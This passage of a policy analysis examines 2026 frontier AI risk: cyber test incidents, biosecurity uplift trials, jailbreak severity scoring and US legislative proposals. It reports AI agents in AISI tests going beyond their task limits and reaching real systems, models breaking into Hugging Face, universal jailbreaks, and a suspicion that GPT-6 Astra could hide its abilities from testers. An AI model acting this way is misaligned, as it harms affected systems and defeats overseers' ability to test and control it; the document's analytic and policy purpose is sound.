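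The two Sol actions came from a single run out of 35. The other nine runs were by Mythos 5, out of 43, or about a fifth. This figure is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and reused, so the runs were not independent. Some agents also had faulty instructions that led them to believe they could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. But others behaved the same way with correct instructions, so the faulty instructions do not fully explain the behavior.

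The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and stopped the tests within about an hour. Unlike the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, these agents did not escape from a closed environment.

Some commentators suspected the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off powerful new models, according to the legal news service Out-Law. That suspicion is more plausible for a company with a model to sell than for AISI, which has no product and had to admit mistakes in its own test. Hugging Face also had its own evidence of the break-in at the company.

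These incidents differ from misuse because the person giving the task has no harmful aim, so vetting customers and delaying releases do little to prevent them. The useful precautions are tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during tests, and tasks that a model can solve without breaking the rules. The incidents therefore justify a lot of worry about how organisations test models, but less about who can buy them.

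The summer's incidents do provide some evidence about misuse. Models reached real systems, often using only exposed login details, whereas AISI's test ranges are usually criticized for having no active defenders. If an agent can break into real systems by accident, an attacker who had the same model without safeguards could presumably do so on purpose.

Models may not behave better as they become more capable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. But AISI reported in September that, in its simulations, Astra made unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests measured different behaviour, so both findings can be right.

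### How restrictions compare with ability

CyScenarioBench allows a rough comparison between companies. In June, Epoch AI collected the scores of Anthropic's models and confirmed with Irregular that results from different laboratories were comparable. The scores for Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from a later assessment by Irregular, so small differences may not be meaningful.

| Model | CyScenarioBench | Zero Energy (results of 1 December) | Who could use it at first | Known US government limits |
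|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17% | Not reported | The public | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | Never succeeded | About 20 companies, for 13 days | Asked for a limited release and approved the partners |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29% | Not reported | About 50 organisations | Opposed wider access in April |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 37% | Not reported | A small group of defenders; the public got Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards | Export controls on both versions in June |
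| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Not reported | Not reported | Anyone who could run the downloaded weights | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | Succeeded in every completed run | The public, without the strongest cyber functions | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not reported | Succeeded in every run | The public, without the strongest cyber functions | None |

Up to the end of June, the government's limits on models matched their ability at cyberattacks fairly well. Officials left alone Opus 4.8, the weakest of the four models with scores at that point, and intervened over the other three. One official's description of Sol as "Mythos-like" was reasonable, since Sol scored within about two percentage points of Mythos Preview. One exception is GPT-5.5, which the public could use from April even though it matched the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos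 in cyber attack tests*.

The fear stopped matching the evidence between June and September. Officials at first limited Sol to about 20 partners, and it never broke into Zero Energy. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly less than two months after Sol's public launch, and Astra broke in every time it completed a run. On CyScenarioBench, Sol scored 10 points above Opus 4.8, and Astra scored 32 points above Sol. If ability alone decided the limits, Astra would have had much stricter ones.

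Officials could not have known in June how Sol would do on Zero Energy, because AISI published the results in December. It is fairer to criticise the later decision, but only if Astra added more harm than Sol.

Alarm did not follow the evidence closely over time either. The US government imposed its strictest measures in June, when nobody had reported a matching rise in attacks. By December there was evidence that models were much more capable and that attackers were using them more, but no known US limit was as strict as June's. Developers followed the evidence more closely. OpenAI slowed its work when it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, and Anthropic delayed a model in November because its classifiers were not good enough. The NCSC's warnings also became more specific as it saw more attacks, although the Five Eyes had been warning of the danger since June.

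### Why Astra had looser limits than Sol

Better safeguards are one possible reason. In OpenAI's test of attempted jailbreaks, Sol complied with 41% of the requests and Astra with 8.5%. If attackers made the same number of attempts on each model, about five times as many would succeed with Sol. Astra would then be the more dangerous release only if each success with it did more than about five times as much extra damage as a success with Sol.

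Which model is the safer release depends on the target. Both models might get into a weakly protected company's network, in which case Astra's safeguards would make it the safer release. But Sol might achieve nothing against a network like Zero Energy, and then even a few successful jailbreaks of Astra would add more harm. The calculation also leaves out classifiers, account monitoring, and attackers who keep trying until something works.

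OpenAI, however, launched Sol with what were then its strongest safeguards, after an automated search for jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a high-end AI chip. Officials still limited it. Good results can also become outdated. In February, AISI introduced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That was before Astra's release, so it does not show that Astra's safeguards fail, but it is a reason to keep testing them.

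Another possibility is that defenders were better prepared by September. Software makers had issued patches at record rates, and organisations that protect infrastructure had early access to Astra's full abilities. But many of the software makers' customers were not ready for Astra. The attacks the NCSC saw that autumn succeeded because organisations had neglected basic security.

A settled procedure probably made more difference. In June officials had days to react to a finished model, with no agreed way to review it. By September they had the August framework, and the US government was among Astra's first testers. Officials who knew they could examine a model in advance may have been less inclined to approve its customers one by one. OpenAI had also decided on its own to keep the strongest cyber functions from the public, so officials had less to demand.

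Officials may also have become less afraid. Two months after Sol's public release, no disaster had followed, and the June restrictions had annoyed companies and security professionals. The lack of a disaster would be a poor reason to relax, because a safe summer with Sol is little evidence about a much more capable model. There is no direct evidence that fading alarm caused the change. The framework is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials found Astra's safeguards convincing or asked fewer questions than they had about Sol. Based on this incomplete evidence, the safeguards and the new procedure seem to explain more of the change than fading alarm does.

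### The strongest evidence on each side

Sceptics can point out that the rise in AI-assisted attacks in late 2026 relied heavily on cheap open models and old weaknesses, so withholding the best American models would have prevented little of it. GPT-5.5 has been public since April without a known catastrophe. When Anthropic repeated the tasks behind the June shutdown, much weaker models could do them too.

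The lack of a catastrophe is only moderately reassuring, because the most capable models have never been available to the public without safeguards. The danger may have been small, or the restrictions may have worked. The release of GPT-5.5 doesn't show which, since that model had safeguards too.

People who are alarmed have the better evidence about capability. In April the best model finished an attack on a small, weakly defended network three times in ten. By December two models could reliably break into a much more secure network. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so at a median cost of $168. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because defenders cannot yet rely on autonomous systems.

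Their case is strongest about the near future. If open-weight models continue to trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, one could match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. That forecast is uncertain because AISI measured the lag mostly on easier tasks. But if it is right, the low damage so far is a poor guide to future damage, and organisations that have not fixed their basic security have only a few months to do it.

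## Whether the fear matches the evidence on biological weapons

Biological attacks are so rare that there is hardly any record to compare with the warnings, and a decade without an attack would be only weak evidence against them. If the chance of a man-made epidemic were 0.3% a year, the chance of having none in ten years would be 97%. If AI raised the yearly chance to 1.5%, the chance of having none would still be 86%.

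Researchers therefore depend on tests, which are less realistic than those in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute can let a model attack a realistic copy of a company's network, but nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon. Volunteers do harmless substitute tasks instead, and someone has to judge how closely these resemble the dangerous work. The results also depend on the person the model is advising, because much laboratory skill is "tacit knowledge", which people learn through practice and find hard to write down.

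### How an uplift study works

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines "uplift" in AI safety research as an increase in what people can do because they have access to AI. To measure it, researchers randomly divide people with similar skills into two groups. One group can use AI models and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. The researchers then compare how well the groups do on the same tasks. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was much better to begin with.

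Researchers can report uplift as a ratio or a difference, and the two can give very different impressions. If success rises from 1% to 4%, the uplift is fourfold, but only three more people in every hundred succeed.

James Zhang describes these trials as a direct way to measure marginal uplift, but a trial whose comparison group has no AI measures what AI in general adds to the internet. A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to know what that model adds to the ones people already have, so the comparison group should have access to an existing model.

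Early trials found little evidence to support the fear. In 2024, the research organisation RAND had people plan a biological attack with and without the models of the time, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI ran a trial that year with 50 biology PhDs and 50 students, and the small improvements from using a model were not statistically significant. Both trials tested models that are long out of date, and neither involved laboratory work.

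### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the process of making a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. About half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

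The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had expected far more people to succeed. At the observed rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

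Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the AI group's opinion of the models fell during the trial.

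The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks. It is less useful as an upper limit on the danger. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which made their work easier than an attacker's, but they had only four hours of training in using AI and could not study at home. Developers also launched four new frontier models during the trial, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. One of METR's researchers helped run the trial.

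### Why novices did better at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets that experts had also attempted, novices with AI beat experts without it. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

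The study has some weaknesses. Only ten people did the written tasks, alternating between working with and without AI, and a few of them found some of the questions online. Everyone knew which condition they were in. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so some participants probably did worse than if they had just submitted the models' answers.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the difference between the two studies is only partly due to models supplying knowledge but not practical skill. The team, from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, reviewed the laboratory trial's notebooks and AI conversations. In one task, 60 people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials, but only 29 had a plan that could have worked. The models had frequently given wrong advice. Twelve of those 29 people (41%)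 succeeded, so hands-on skill was a smaller obstacle than the original results implied.

The 41% figure may be too high, because people who chose a workable plan may also have been better at laboratory work. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled badly written questions better. The reassuring result therefore comes from models that newer ones have replaced, and there seems to be no comparable laboratory trial of the newer models.

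People with some scientific training may also warrant more attention than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists are more likely to gain speed and breadth. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) recounts five cases, described by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development. Such research can also have legitimate purposes, so the cases are better evidence of who is using AI for sensitive biology than of an intention to attack.

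There is less evidence about how much trained people gain. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's system card, describes a virology planning exercise in which people using Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete plan. This comparison comes closer to measuring marginal risk because it sets a new model against earlier ones. But Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5, so at least some of the variation is probably noise.

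### What the troubleshooting tests leave out

The best-known test of practical knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions are about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 experts wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience, and 322 remained after review and testing on non-experts.

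By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, and 21.6% for experts. The model's score was only three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra's, and it did worse than earlier models on two other biology tests, so SecureBio saw no sudden jump in ability.

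Other tests show similar results. On a test of laboratory work with human pathogens, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 48% to 61% for 13 models, compared with 31% for experts.

The expert scores are low partly because multiple-response questions require a person to identify every correct statement, usually in 15 to 30 minutes and without help from colleagues. How models compare with people also depends on the task. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025), models beat the average human at virology troubleshooting, but every model fell below the median expert at repairing faulty laboratory instructions.

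These scores don't show whether someone could obtain materials, notice that an experiment had gone wrong or carry out the correction. Experts also write the questions, and Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer. SecureBio's scores leave out questions that a model refused, so they measure the accuracy of the answers it gave, not how much help the public can get from it.

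METR argues that companies can no longer rely on low scores to rule out danger, because models now beat experts on most of these tests. But a high score does not prove danger either, as the laboratory trial showed. Some newer tests are closer to real work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model carries out part of a laboratory project on harmless organisms, though only in simulation.

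### What forecasters expect

Forecasters have tried to estimate probabilities from this evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) estimated the chance of a man-made epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the institute's later survey of another 77 forecasters about the laboratory trial. That survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, and included laboratory accidents.

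| Who | What they assumed | Median chance in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 46 experts | No special assumption | 0.3% |
| 46 experts | AI matches a top team of virologists on troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| 46 experts | AI lets half of non-experts make a known virus | 1.25% |
| 46 experts | The same, with better protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |
| 77 forecasters | No special assumption, before the trial results | 0.3% |
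| 65 of the same forecasters | No special assumption, after the trial results | 0.2% |
| The later panel | A new trial in which 25% succeed with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
| The later panel | A new trial in which 50% succeed | 1.3% |

Most of the first panel did not expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the panel's forecast would put the risk at 1.5%. Yet the second panel, surveyed after o3 reached that level, still gave a median of 0.3%. The panels had different members, so their estimates are not directly comparable, but the lower figure suggests that the milestone seemed less important to experts once a model had reached it, and the 1.5% figure is a poor estimate of today's risk.

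The laboratory results changed the forecasts a little. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% and 6.6% did. Virologists overestimated the most, predicting 40% and 30%. Even so, only 26 of the 65 people who answered the follow-up survey lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, while 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Forecasters seem to think the risk depends on much more than how well novices do in a laboratory.

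The experts also disagreed more than the medians show. In the first round of the second survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk, but the scenario they considered combined limits on models with screening by the companies that sell DNA, so the forecast does not show how much the limits on models would achieve alone.

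### Why the government's tests cover hacking and not biology

Companies added special safeguards for biology before adding them for hacking. In 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections, and OpenAI took precautions for ChatGPT agent and treated GPT-5 as "High" for biology and chemistry. OpenAI first applied its High-level cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model in March 2026, with GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

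In June, the government tests ordered by Executive Order 14409 covered only cyber capabilities, but companies were still worried about biology too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the models High in both areas, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* cites both as reasons for limiting access to models of that class.

The evidence partly explains why the government put hacking ahead of biology. By June, Mythos Preview had found flaws in real software and completed an attack on a simulated network, while the main laboratory trial in biology had found no significant effect. Officials who could deal with only one danger had good reason to start with hacking. But weaker evidence doesn't justify leaving biology out of the government's tests altogether, since testing is one way to get better evidence.

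Visibility probably mattered too. Anthropic's April warning about hacking had alarmed bankers and officials, and nothing comparable had happened in biology. Officials knew about the biological danger, since Hong and colleagues list the White House among the institutions that had already drawn attention to it in 2025, but a finished hacking model was a more urgent problem.

The agencies involved may have reinforced this, since those with important roles under the order deal mainly with intelligence, finance and computer networks. Much of the defence against epidemics also lies outside AI policy. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, recommends measures such as screening DNA orders, licensing sensitive laboratory equipment and monitoring wastewater. Strong measures like these could justify lighter controls on AI models, but Gounder sees gaps in both DNA screening and the federal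 rules on risky research.

Nobody has published the drafters' reasons, so any explanation is tentative. The order came two months after the Mythos announcement and responded to many of the same worries. That timing makes it more likely that the drafters reacted to the more visible risk than that they carefully compared the two.

### Vast harm against real-world barriers

People who want early restrictions argue that even a small chance of an epidemic is too much. Anthropic bases its case on a "combination of high consequences and increasing plausibility". AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* proposes limiting expert-level help to people who genuinely need it.

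*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the harm if AI raised the share of science graduates who could make a complex virus by 10 percentage points and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 divided by 0.0085), so the result depends as much on how bad an epidemic would be as on how likely it is. Eleven reviewers reached similar medians, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

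Sceptics can reply that the first assumption has not come true. The laboratory trial found no such increase, even though the organisers supplied the building, equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to find. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks failed. MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition reports in *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) that quite a few scientists consider current measures sufficient. Restrictions also affect legitimate research. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) notes that some companies' policies are slowing public access to AI agents that can use biological tools.

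*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their SecureBio colleagues, 2026) argues that this gives too much weight to inexperience. It divides tacit knowledge into skills that people learn at very different speeds. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The paper argues that some dangerous work needs only the basic skills, and points out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022.

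The trial provides some evidence for each side. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, far more than the researchers had expected, but very few of them completed all the core tasks.

The large number of trained biologists can also support the sceptics. Almost none of them attack anyone, even though they already have the basic skills, so a lack of skill may not be what prevents most attacks. The reply is that AI could matter a great deal to the few people who want to cause an epidemic and don't know how. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many such people there are, which no test of a model can show.

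METR thinks a few months of higher risk from a hosted model may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely, but it does not extend this reasoning to releases that nobody can reverse. Open-weight releases are irreversible, so the lack of a laboratory trial with 2026 models is a much more serious gap for them than for hosted models.

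## Proposals for tying restrictions to measured risk

In June 2026, Anthropic and US officials argued over how serious a jailbreak was, with no agreed scale for measuring it. Several proposals since then, most of them still drafts, would set in advance what evidence counts, who judges it and what happens next.

### A severity score for jailbreaks

In June, Anthropic began drafting a common score for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. In July it published an early version called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The scale runs from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

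An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including other companies' models. Breadth is how many different targets or offensive tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores zero for breadth. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique scores zero for discoverability if specialists needed months to find it or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential, and gets full marks if it is already public.

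Assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise that level at their discretion, for instance if there is no quick fix, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is CJS-0.

Capability gain is close to marginal risk, and it depends on when it is measured. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a widely used piece of software. A jailbroken model would have scored well above zero if it had found Log4Shell before any other tool could, but a model that finds it today scores CJS-0 because every security scanner already detects it.

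This moving baseline prevents panic over abilities that are already widespread. But like all marginal measures, it lets small increases in risk add up. Once several companies' models can be jailbroken to perform the same dangerous task, each new jailbreak for that task counts as no added risk, so no developer has much reason to fix its own.

The draft also doesn't specify what a government should do at each level. Anthropic has promised to immediately start deploying countermeasures against the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks.

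The Frontier Model Forum released what looks like a later version in November. It grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's criteria. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for ordinary software flaws. The Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that it is an industry-supported nonprofit with six member companies. These are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so AI companies are still writing the scale used to grade jailbreaks of their own models.

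### Scoring the June report

The Amazon report that led to the shutdown of Fable 5 is a good test of the July draft because people who agree on the facts can score the report very differently.

| Criterion | Case for a low score | Case for a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Much weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration | The tasks were too easy to show what else the technique might unlock |
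| Breadth | Fable 5 wrote exploit code for only one flaw | It found several flaws, in both old and new code |
| Ease of weaponisation | The researchers had to carry out several steps by hand | The requests took little skill with language models |
| Discoverability | A trusted partner found the technique and reported it privately | Describing the work differently was enough, so others could easily have found it |

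On Anthropic's account, capability gain is zero, so the result is CJS-0 and the other three rows don't matter. An official who gives even one point for capability gain has to score the other rows too. The official could then raise the level because security experts expected a proper fix to take weeks, and Anthropic would have no way to lower it.

The scale would not have settled the dispute, but would have narrowed it to whether the technique gave attackers anything new. A neutral tester could have found out by trying the technique on harder tasks that weaker models fail. As far as is publicly known, nobody did this before the order.

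A common scale might also have exposed inconsistent treatment. On 10 July, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'* (Kahn, 2026) reported jailbreaks in the model that appeared at least as severe as the one found in Fable 5. A universal jailbreak would score high on breadth almost by definition. The US government had just cleared GPT-5.6 and is not known to have put export controls on it. Officials may have had a good reason for treating the two models differently, but they didn't have to give one.

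Any score also depends on jailbreaks reaching someone who can assess them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says that outside researchers often have no way to report a jailbreak to the developer, and argues that policymakers should hear about jailbreaks too. Anthropic has opened a reporting programme for Fable 5, but receives and reviews the reports itself.

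### Hazard levels borrowed from nuclear and biological safety

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy proposal from November, proposes that the government grade whole models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define hazard levels and the safeguards each requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

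The proposal borrows from two existing systems. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities by how far harm from an accident could spread, based largely on how much radioactive material is in the building. Biosafety levels run from one to four and depend on factors such as how easily a germ spreads, how ill it makes people and whether doctors can treat it.

AI fits this approach awkwardly. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but they have to infer a model's ability from tests, and that ability changes when somebody gives the model better tools or trains it further. The levels would also need frequent revision, because at the rate the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete more than doubles in the six months the agencies would spend writing the levels. Levels defined by what a model can do, such as breaking into a defended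 network unaided, would last longer than levels defined by a score on a particular test, which would soon be useless.

Unlike a severity score, a hazard level in this tradition would also presumably ignore what competitors have already released, since a tank of nerve agent is just as dangerous when the factory next door has one too. That avoids the problem of small increases in risk adding up, but it could require heavy safeguards for a model that adds almost no risk. The two measures could be used together, with hazard levels determining which safeguards a model needs and severity scores determining how urgently to act when someone gets past them.

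The levels could draw on a reasonable range of safeguards. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* describes five that developers already use: filtering training data, further training, monitoring, access control and testing before deployment. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that OpenAI's June blueprint for federal rules relies on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not exist yet. A hazard scale would have the same problem.

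The November proposal would put teams of federal examiners inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models, to check that safeguards match the level of risk. The examiners would deal only with national security. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks in AI used for high-risk military and intelligence work could also face civil liability.

### The bills in Congress

Neither scale gives officials new legal power, which would have to come from Congress. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three of the four proposals in the table. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the fourth, the AI Kill Switch Act, followed the break-in at Hugging Face.

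| Proposal | What would trigger government action | Main powers and duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | A model found to be dangerous | Government can block the model, but sets no binding safety standards | Revised version proposed |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | A plan to release an advanced model | Developer needs approval first | Proposed |
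| SAFE AI Act | A dangerous model, or abilities growing too fast | Government can block models and limit the growth of capabilities; evaluators work inside companies; developers are liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A model judged risky | Government can shut down or restrict the model | Unveiled in the House in July |

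None of them is law. The first three would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations.

The MONITOR Act is the closest to ordinary licensing, because developers would have to wait for permission. The FRONTIER Act would intervene less often, but giving a regulator the power to block models without setting binding standards could leave developers guessing what would satisfy the regulator. The Foundation for American Innovation made the same complaint about the informal system in June. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. At AISI's February rate, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 14-fold in that time.

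In September, senators were also discussing a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). "Reasonable steps" is flexible enough to keep up with the technology, but it is also vague. In June, the two sides would certainly have disagreed about whether Anthropic had met that standard.

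A numerical standard is clearer, provided the regulator runs enough tests. Suppose a law restricts any model that breaks into a test network at least half the time. If the regulator makes ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 40% has a 37% chance of being restricted by mistake, and one with a true rate of 60% has a 17% chance of escaping restriction. With 100 attempts, these chances fall to about 3% and 2%. AISI's median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so 100 attempts at that price would cost about $17,000, far less than the cost of delaying a model for a week. However, more attempts would not correct for differences between the test network and real ones.

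The Center for American Progress focuses more on what happens after a restriction. It accepts that the president may need a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, but wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overturn the decision. These protections would apply whatever legal authority an administration uses, and would cover open-weight models. Time limits also matter. A two-week limit on the June order would have required officials to defend their evidence before a judge by 26 June or let the order lapse. Instead, Fable 5 stayed offline until Anthropic and the Commerce Department reached a settlement.

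People who want the government to have fewer powers mostly worry about overlapping rules. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaces state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. He was responding to Senator Maria Cantwell's six principles for AI legislation, set out in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the September draft would have overridden state AI laws while letting the federal government block unsafe models. The three bills that Transformer compares would leave stronger state laws in place.

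By contrast, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026 to ask for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Some developers now want binding requirements too. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release.

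Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January. Johnson reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, has said AI regulation would be a top priority for his party's new majority. President Trump could still veto whatever it passes.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have already given outsiders access without a law requiring it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes giving six staff members of METR, the evaluation nonprofit, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. At that point, Anthropic's other evaluators had less access and more limited rights to publish. By the end of November, Johnson listed the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture alongside METR as embedded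 evaluators.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. METR's written terms with Anthropic give it more freedom, although much depends on how each company uses its right to redact.

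Researchers argue in a paper on embedded assessments, listed by GovAI, that evaluators working inside a company can see risks that a test of the finished model would miss, because those risks depend on the company's internal systems and practices. The break-in at Hugging Face, which Woodward and Rogoyski blame on poor containment, was a risk of this kind. An evaluator who could read the test plans might have noticed that the models were badly isolated.

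Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Bank examiners can get a bank to change what it is doing because a regulator with legal powers backs them, but their reports are generally confidential. METR, by contrast, can publish its findings but cannot stop a release, and it has access only as long as Anthropic allows it. Evaluators who rely on a company's goodwill for access may also hesitate to embarrass it. The federal examiners in the November proposal would have a right to be inside the company, which would remove that worry, though they might publish less.

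### Pauses, limits on computing power and a British plan

In his essay of 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested slowing AI development either by limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research or by stopping them from training and deploying new models until they have developed matching safeguards. He was open to both but preferred pauses, because a company that wants to end a pause has a reason to build safer technology. He suggested that a new law could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is warranted. The center is apparently CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, under a new name.

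A limit on computing power is easier to enforce than a pause, because danger is much harder to measure than chips or electricity. But it would slow careful and careless companies equally, and better training methods would gradually weaken it. Pauses are more closely tied to risk, so they depend on accurate tests. A model that can hide its abilities from testers, as OpenAI suspects GPT-6 Astra could, might end a pause by appearing harmless.

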